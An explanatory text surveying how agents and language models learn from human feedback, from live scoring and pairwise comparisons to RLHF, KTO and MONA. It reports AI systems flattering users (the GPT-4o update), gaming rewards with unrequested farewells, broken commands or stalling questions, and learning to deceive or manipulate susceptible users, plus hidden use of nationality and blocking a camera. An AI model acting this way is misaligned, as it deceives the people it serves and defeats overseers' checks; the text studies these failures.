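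Li's table suggests that posed expressions are easier to decode than spontaneous ones, but a trainer who has to keep posing must make an extra effort to give feedback. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) makes the related point that when experiments ask people to teach through their reactions, the feedback becomes partly explicit. A decoder trained on posed faces may also fail once people stop posing, and neither Li's study nor Cui's tested this.

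### Consent to passive sensing

A trainer chooses whether to press a key, but she cannot control her error-related potentials in the same way, and she may frown without noticing. Agreeing to one recording session is therefore different from agreeing to a device that interprets her reactions all day. Visitors or children who walk past the camera may not have agreed to anything.

The researchers obtained written or recorded consent, but telling people how their reactions will be used can affect the measurement. Li and colleagues required signed forms, with a parent's consent for anyone under 18, and dropped five people who lacked it. Cui and colleagues told people they were being recorded but didn't explain how the recordings would be used until afterwards. They had to withhold this because people who know that their facial expressions train an agent may change them, as Li's visitors did. A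 company selling such a robot would have to tell users that their expressions train it, so results from uninformed observers may not apply to them.

Cui and colleagues also describe deliberate misuse. Someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, infer their views on sensitive subjects, and use the results to make the messages more persuasive. People who know how the system works could also exploit it, for example by faking reactions to change how a hospital robot moves through crowded corridors, in ways that disadvantage everyone else there.

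## Why pairwise comparisons replaced live scores

A camera or an EEG cap saves the trainer from pressing keys, but she still has to watch everything the agent does. She can manage this if the agent learns in 15 minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Atari games for 50 million steps each. At 15 steps per second, that is about 926 hours of play, or 23 working weeks. The software also ran 16 copies of each game at once. A trainer who sent one signal every 25 steps, as Deep TAMER's trainers did, would have sent two million. She would also have had to keep the same standards and about the same reaction time throughout.

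Christiano and colleagues wanted to reduce the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. They showed people pairs of recorded clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The steps in each clip are recorded, so the software doesn't have to infer what a person was reacting to. For an Atari game, people compared 5,500 pairs, or about five hours of footage.

### From comparisons to a reward function

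The method has two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, and the other is a reward model, r̂, which gives a number for each step. To predict which clip a person will prefer, the software adds up the model's rewards over each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

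The Bradley–Terry model is a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose the model gives a total of 3 to a clip of a robot walking and 1 to a clip of it stumbling. It then predicts a 0.88 probability that a person will prefer the walking clip. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If she chooses the walking clip, the error is 0.13, and the model hardly changes. If she chooses the stumbling clip, the error is 2.13, and training brings the two totals closer together or reverses their order. She can also call the clips equal, which pulls the totals together, or say that she can't compare them, and then the software discards the pair.

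People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is clearly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single mistaken key press cannot produce an enormous error.

A comparison doesn't show which step made one clip better, so the model has to infer this from many comparisons in which the same kind of step appears alongside different ones. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the time.

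### Training while people compare

The agent keeps playing while people make their comparisons. Its play supplies new clips, the comparisons update the reward model, and the agent learns from the latest version of that model through an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike a TAMER agent, it gives substantial weight to distant rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99 in Atari and 0.995 in the robotics tasks.

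Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized predictions. To choose which clips to show people, the software drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the models' predictions varied most, since human comparisons of those pairs should be most informative. This was a rough guide to which pairs would help, and in some tasks choosing pairs at random worked better.

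People made many of the comparisons early in training, including some of clips from an agent that still moved at random. They then made comparisons at a gradually slower rate, but continued because a better agent reaches situations that are new to the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the model captured only part of the true reward. In the table tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

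### What the agents learned

The robotics tasks, such as Hopper, Ant and Cheetah, were simulated. Contractors received a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight robotics tasks.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched agents trained on the real reward |
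| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, sometimes as good as with the real reward or better |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | Flipped, landed upright and repeated |
| Cheetah running on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro, a racing game | about 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

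The last three behaviours had no programmed reward. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, which took under an hour for each of the two robots. All the experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also replaced the people with a program that always chose the clip with more real reward. In most robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful as the program's and equally useful. They were clearly better in Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot standing upright. In Qbert, agents trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human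 feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

### Testing scores against comparisons

Unlike live scoring, the new method had people judge a small sample of recorded clips, and compare the clips instead of scoring them. The method saves human time through sampling and through the reward model, which predicts rewards for the steps nobody judged. These savings don't depend on comparing clips, because people could also score just a small sample.

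Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially in the robotics tasks. They published no measurements of this, but they did test how well the reward model learned from each kind of label. A program supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict those labels.

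Comparisons worked much better than scores in the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because rewards there vary greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. In Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The scores in both cases were accurate, so the test didn't measure how reliably people score. It shows that, depending on the task, comparisons can be easier to learn from even when nobody makes mistakes.

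*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) reports a better result for scores. A program scored whole episodes of 300 steps, and the resulting agents did as well as or better than agents trained with PEBBLE, a later comparison method that received more than three times as many labels. However, each comparison covered only two clips of 50 steps, so PEBBLE's labels covered only slightly more behaviour in total. This experiment also involved no people.

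Later authors gave other reasons for the switch. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2019 survey, argue that it is hard to judge a single movement by a robot whose body is unlike a human's, so ranking longer stretches of behaviour is more natural. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that people who give simple positive or negative feedback are unpredictable and stop once the agent has learned the task. Both points fit the evidence from live training, but Christiano and colleagues gave neither as a reason. They also did not mention trainers' bias towards positive feedback or the reward loops it causes.

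### Two raters with different scales

Suppose two people score the same three clips from 0 to 10.

| Clip | Generous rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 1 |

Suppose a generous rater and a strict rater agree that clip A is best and clip C is worst. If the generous rater scores only C and the strict rater scores only A, the software may receive a 7 for C and a 5 for A, and learn that C is better. If each rater compares two clips instead, it doesn't matter who gets which pair. Comparisons also avoid this problem when one person's standards rise during a long session, as long as she judges both clips in a pair at the same time.

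Comparisons discard the size of the differences. The strict rater saw a wider gap between A and B than the generous one did, yet both answered "A". The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the size of a gap from how often people agree. If 60% prefer A, it gives a difference of 0.41 in total reward, and if 90% do, it gives 2.20. A tiny flaw that everyone notices is therefore scored as a serious one.

Asking people how much they prefer one clip to the other can recover some of this. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared two robot movements by setting a slider between them. The robot learned significantly better from the slider than from plain choices, both in simulation and with real users. Users found plain choices slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, no less expressive.

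### A reward function with no fixed zero

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, so comparisons remove a trainer's general bias towards positive feedback. But they don't determine whether a typical step should earn a positive or a negative reward.

In the earlier three-square corridor example, the programmed reward is −1 for every move except the last, which earns 0. Over three steps, a clip of the agent walking to the goal totals −2, and a clip of it pacing back and forth totals −3. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the walk is preferred. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the totals to 4 and 3, but the difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't distinguish these two reward functions, no matter how many are collected.

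The two rewards lead to opposite behaviour if the episode ends at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the agent finishes under the original reward but paces forever when 2 is added to it. Adding any constant above about 1.11 has this effect. A reward model fitted to the comparisons can therefore create the loops that Knox and Stone found with generous trainers, even though the comparisons are all correct.

Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so they normalized the model's predictions to have a mean of zero. That level could still be wrong for an episodic task, because a mean of zero requires some steps to have positive rewards.

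Their agents avoided the problem because their episodes did not end. In the robotics tasks, falling over brought a penalty instead of ending the episode. In Atari, the game restarted, but the agent received no signal that anything had ended, so it was given what looked like one continuous game. This is close to Knox and Stone's remedy of treating every task as continuing, but Christiano and colleagues gave a different reason for it. They wanted all the information about the task to come from people, and ending an episode when the robot fell would have revealed that falling matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that researchers may have kept episodes at a fixed length partly because reward models learned from comparisons perform so badly when the length varies.

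Another remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode ends, with the reward for the empty steps fixed at 0. Suppose one clip shows the agent stepping into the goal, followed by two empty steps, and the other shows three steps of pacing. Under the original reward, the totals are 0 and −3. Adding 2 to every real step changes them to 2 and 3, so the model predicts that people prefer pacing. Their answers would contradict this, and training would lower the constant.

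### How much information scores carry

Yu, Aronson and colleagues argue in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) that researchers have given up on scores too soon. They had 90 crowdworkers judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half answered "good" or "bad", and half gave a score from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first, but the participants were not told.

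| Type of answer | Share of clips on which people agreed with their first answer |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score, exactly the same | 25.2% |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% |

The comparison is fair to the yes-or-no answers, even with the generous allowance of two points either way, because someone choosing at random would match her own earlier answer half the time with two options but only about 40% of the time within two points on this scale. Scores also did about as well as yes-or-no answers at tracking the quantities that TAMER, COACH and Policy Shaping try to learn, and they took no longer to give.

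The study also supports the case against scores. Of the 45 people who gave scores, 27 scored the second hundred clips significantly differently from the first, compared with 15 of the 45 who answered "good" or "bad". The robot behaved the same way both times, so these people's standards had shifted within half an hour. On average, each scorer differed significantly from 84% of the other scorers.

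Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, sorts such scores into a high group and a low group. It puts each new score in whichever group leaves the two further apart, and weights it by how clearly it belongs there. They trained one TAMER agent per person and ran each ten times on the real robot, where the return could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY earned 4.22 more on average than agents trained on "good" or "bad" feedback, and 5.12 more than agents trained on raw scores.

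Scores therefore contained extra information, but it helped only after the software had adjusted for how each person used the scale. Yu and colleagues did not include pairwise comparisons, so their results don't contradict the claim that comparisons are more consistent. Their participants also judged one recorded action at a time at their own pace, which removed the problems of timing and attention.

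### Turning live ratings into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* turns live ratings into comparisons, using the recordings of the 50 people who trained GUIDE's agents. The software takes a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds, and compares every pair, giving 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, it records a tie. It then moves the window along and repeats the process, and fits a reward model to all the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

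Suppose a trainer rates two moments 0.6 and 0.3 early in the session, then rates a similar pair 0.1 and −0.2 later, when she expects more. A model trained to predict her ratings receives conflicting targets for similar moments, but a model trained on comparisons doesn't, because the first moment in each pair is rated higher both times.

People often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of behaviour at different times, which is evidence that their standards shifted. Random inattention would produce the same pattern. But the agents did worse when the researchers compared ratings from the whole session instead of only those given within five seconds of each other, which suggests that ratings given close together are more comparable.

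*Pref-GUIDE* changes only the phase after the trainer has left, when a reward model replaces her. Its agents beat GUIDE's in Bowling and both maze tasks when the trainers were the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, but fell slightly below GUIDE's in the treasure hunt when all 50 people were included. Comparisons within a short window remove the effect of slow changes in a trainer's standards, but they don't help much if her ratings are poor.

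A second version lets all 50 people's reward models vote on each comparison and uses the share of votes as the label. This version did best overall, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward written by experts. However, each of its agents learned from 50 people's feedback, while GUIDE's agents had one trainer each. The extra data doesn't fully explain the result, because a single model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons did not match the voting version in the mazes. Both maze tasks also end when the agent succeeds, so the undetermined constant could affect those results too.

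### What people judge when they compare

The 2017 formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward, which researchers call its *partial return*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Stone and four others, argues that people also consider where a clip starts and where it leads. The paper proposes that they judge by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

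regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\* is the best return the agent could still achieve from a state.

Suppose Kermitbot is five moves from the water and receives −1 for every move except the last. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the water, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip total −2, so the 2017 formula predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The best return from the start is −4. After two steps towards the water, the best return is −2, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. After two steps away, the best return is −6, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If the formula uses negative regret instead of total reward, it predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

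A clip's regret is also the negative sum of its advantages under the best policy, whereas COACH uses advantages under the agent's current policy. Using regret also removes the ambiguity about a constant added to the reward. A constant that makes it better to avoid the goal changes which clips have zero regret, so the model predicts different answers.

To test the idea, Knox and his co-authors taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount on most moves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Regret predicted people's answers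 better than partial return, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

Both models led to near-perfect driving when they had plenty of comparisons, but with fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. It did so although the data favoured partial return to some extent, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons just to help that model. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than random driving. But all the human data come from one small game whose rules people had just learned, and a regret model is harder to fit because V\* changes every time the reward model does.

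### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the software assumes they judge by partial return, then according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, the software learns the advantage of each action under the best policy and treats it as a reward to add up over time.

Using advantages as rewards does no harm if they are learned perfectly. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent can't accumulate positive reward by going in loops, and the best action is the same at every discount factor. The agent should even learn faster, because the immediate reward is enough to identify the best action.

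Learned values are never perfect, and adding a constant to all of them is enough to spoil this. At the last square of the corridor, with γ = 1, finishing has an advantage of 0 and stepping back has −2. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, finishing earns 1.5 once. Stepping back and then forward earns −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and the agent can repeat that forever. An agent that takes the action with the highest value, as a TAMER agent does, still finishes, since 1.5 is more than −0.5.

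In simulation, the two ways of using the learned values performed differently in only 75 of the paper's 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the highest-reward loop's total, together with whether the task should end, predicted which did better. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, its correct value, but not all the way. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for why the 2017 formula works so well despite describing people poorly, and warns that the agent may still seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason.

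Later work has tried to avoid the difficulty by changing either the algorithm or how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method that derives a policy directly from regret-based comparisons without recomputing V\*. The paper itself studies ways to bring people's judgments into line with the preference model the software uses. According to the paper, regret fits human choices better, but partial return remains attractive because it is simpler and much existing research uses it.

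Christiano and colleagues had already given their contractors instructions of this kind, telling them to choose the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what they saw in it. This amounts to asking for partial return. In Enduro, people still tended to favour clips in which the car was getting closer to passing another, even though it had not yet passed any. Those judgements fit regret better than partial return, and an agent trained on them drove better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score.

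## Human approval as a training signal for language models

Developers of chatbots use pairwise comparisons too, with written responses in place of video clips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. After that, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write its objective as

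average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the predicted reward for response y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the model's policy π has moved from π_ref, the version it had before this stage. A larger β holds it closer to that version, so that it does not give up things like grammatical text to earn more reward.

### One response as one action

This objective gives one reward for a whole response, regardless of what the user writes next. In the maze's terms, each prompt starts an episode and the response is the only move. A positive circuit can hardly form here, because it needs an agent that can collect reward repeatedly within an episode. Generous raters also do no harm, because adding 2 points to every response raises every policy's average equally. Both points are inferences from the form of the objective, not experimental results. Some training algorithms do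 treat each token as a separate action, but the reward model still scores only the finished text, so repeating a phrase earns nothing unless the reward model gives higher scores to repetition or length.

Adding up rewards over a long conversation would change this. Suppose a complete answer gets a thumbs-up worth 1 and the user leaves satisfied, while a vague, friendly reply gets 0.3 on average and the user writes again nine times out of ten. Training on single responses favors the complete answer, but training on the conversation's total reward favors staying vague and never finishing, because the expected total is then 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. An agent that gets approval for each step of a long task is in the same position as the robot that paced in front of its trainer. This is again an inference, and the numbers are invented.

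Other lessons from live training apply even without loops. Like the people who train agents live, a chatbot's users may stay silent for many reasons, judge only what they can see, and react to how the model behaves toward them.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

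The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI also lists changes to the way the model used memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training runs that leave out one change at a time, so it is plausible that the thumbs data contributed, but the account does not show how much.

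The update also passed most of its tests. It scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. Its user trials measure, among other things, the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Counting approval cannot show whether a model trained on approval is getting it in the wrong way. Knox and Stone's looping mountain car agents similarly did well by the reward they maximized.

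### Optimizing for hearts

A test at Meta includes numbers that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Love Reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. About one response in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

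Their reward model learned from a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. The label was 1 for a heart and 0 for everything else, so a satisfied user who pressed nothing counted the same as an annoyed one. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom reward them with a heart. It was still good at comparing whole models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried them.

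Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training reward for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, as judged by reward models trained on expert comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
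|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The smaller gain (p = 0.034) is therefore less certain than it looks, while the larger one (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹) could stay significant despite a much larger error of this kind.

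The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The models learned to close conversations themselves, an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

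If messages with "bye" kept their twofold advantage, the extra ones would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The model did not have to plan the repeated farewells, because each goodbye was the response with the highest predicted score at that moment. A model trained to collect hearts over a whole conversation might instead have learned to keep the user talking.

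Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying different weights and favouring the middle version. They suggest it might work better to count hearts only when the response also scores well on helpfulness.

### KTO and single good or bad labels

Han's method needs a separate reward model to turn hearts into training. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) trains the language model directly on responses that people have labelled good or bad. It takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues define an implied reward

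r = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

which is positive if the model has become more likely to write response y than it was at the start. The reference point z is the average of r over the responses the model would now write. For a good response, the loss is

λ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a bad response, r and z swap places. The weight λ can differ between good and bad labels, which helps when one kind is rare. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, also credits this separate treatment with making the method robust to unbalanced labels.

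Suppose the model has become twice as likely to write a certain response, so r is 0.69. If z is 0.2 and β and λ are both 1, the loss is 0.38 if users marked the response as good and 0.62 if they marked it as bad. Training lowers the loss, so a good label makes the response more likely and a bad one makes it less likely. The logistic function is nearly flat at both ends, so further labels have little effect on a response whose probability has already changed a lot, whether in the right direction or the wrong one.

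In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than DPO, a popular method that learns directly from pairs of compared responses. KTO's training data came from splitting each comparison into one good and one bad example, and it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Learning therefore doesn't always require comparisons, even if people are more consistent when they make them. But users choose when to give a thumbs up or down, and KTO learns nothing from the responses they leave unrated. Policy Shaping also ignores silence, while Han's reward model counts it as the worse label.

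### Models that influence their users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the latest version of the model had conversations of one or two turns with users simulated by language models, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

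| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | The user's good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
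| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Before training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice cases. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Unlike Knox's misbehaving Tetris agents, the model had no programmed rule for influencing people and learned the behaviour from ratings alone. In two of the four situations it could respond only once, so a myopic learner can also learn to manipulate people.

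In the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues also made only some of the users exploitable. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. Targeting them gets more reward than treating everyone the same. For example, if 98% of users give +1 for honest advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other 2% do the opposite, honesty towards everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while telling each group what it rewards averages 1. The model could learn to exploit this small difference because the users' descriptions contained clues to which group they belonged to. These clues did not have to state that the user was gullible.

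Mixing ordinary safety data into the training examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of them. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but in the booking task the trained model stopped falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded and turned to a subtler tactic, raising doubts about whether the user should travel. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none at all for the model trained with 2% exploitable users.

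No real users took part, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harmful answers. They acknowledge that their feedback in the advice task was unrealistic. The results show what behavior training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse or whether a model would learn to prolong conversations.

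Paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

### Continual training on live users

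Williams and colleagues trained in rounds because developers could do the same with a deployed product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, now does this with its coding agent, Composer. According to Daily Dose of DS, the company described the system in March 2026. The software collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor argues that using real people avoids the errors any simulated user would introduce.

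Speed matters because each update requires fresh data. In an account of an earlier system that suggests code as people type, Cursor explains that its update is unbiased only if the data come from the version being improved. Deploying a new version of that system and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. A live trainer in the maze supplied fresh data automatically, because she was always watching the current robot.

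In a summary of the Composer post, daily.dev reports that users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. It also describes reward hacking: some versions learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative reward, and others put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both behaviors may have arisen because bad edits were penalized and missing edits were not, so the agent could avoid a penalty by not making edits that might be bad. Han's models had the opposite incentive, because a heart could only raise their reward, and they produced unrequested farewells.

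### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

As training moves to longer tasks, one option is to keep the agent short-sighted on purpose. *MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes this as a safeguard and is named after its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps do not count, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

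TAMER and MONA both rely on a person to consider the future consequences of an agent's actions. TAMER does this to make learning easier, and its trainers may react to results, as Deep TAMER's trainers did in Bowling. MONA tries to stop an agent from learning plans that no person understands, so its overseer should judge whether an action seems sensible without using the action's actual results.

MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, but the code then earns 0.5 on thorough tests and 0.9 on trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours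 trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward, 1.9 instead of 1.5. MONA leaves the code's reward out when training the first step, so both kinds of test earn 1 and the model has no reason to make the tests easy.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced simple tests, high measured reward and poor programs. MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, which makes the setting less natural.

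In the second experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each application from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it learned to describe the same finances in a more or less favourable tone depending on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model did about as well as the finances allowed, and changing the nationality made no difference.

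The third was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. In the version with a neural network, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

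### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In a further loan experiment, approval for each summary was based on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with it. Although the training was still myopic, the hidden use of nationality returned, because summaries that leaked the nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. The method becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on actual outcomes.

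This restriction can make an agent perform worse, because an overseer must judge an email before anyone has replied to it and will not approve a brilliant move that she does not understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. The paper therefore doesn't recommend the method for current systems, because it considers better monitoring enough in most cases. It also partly concedes an objection by Richard Ngo, who questioned whether myopic training is worthwhile. A model might still pursue long plans that it learned in some other way, since MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides.

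Overseers who cannot judge every step would need a model to do it for them. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the grid task with two classifiers, one that predicted the intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned overseer preserves MONA's protection. Heath also did not fully replicate the original contrast, but took those figures from data that Farquhar's team had released.

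MONA does not protect against an undesirable response that earns approval by itself, such as flattery or Han's goodbyes. For flattery, *MONA* cites a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a response's simulated consequences before they judge it. OpenAI has announced a change in a similar direction, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

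These remedies conflict with MONA's rule against using outcomes. A user who can see the results of bad advice is less likely to reward it, but rewarding a model for her later satisfaction can also reward it for influencing what she later feels and believes. No experiment described here has compared the two risks in the same system. Which risk matters more probably depends on how much the model can do between its response and her judgment of it.
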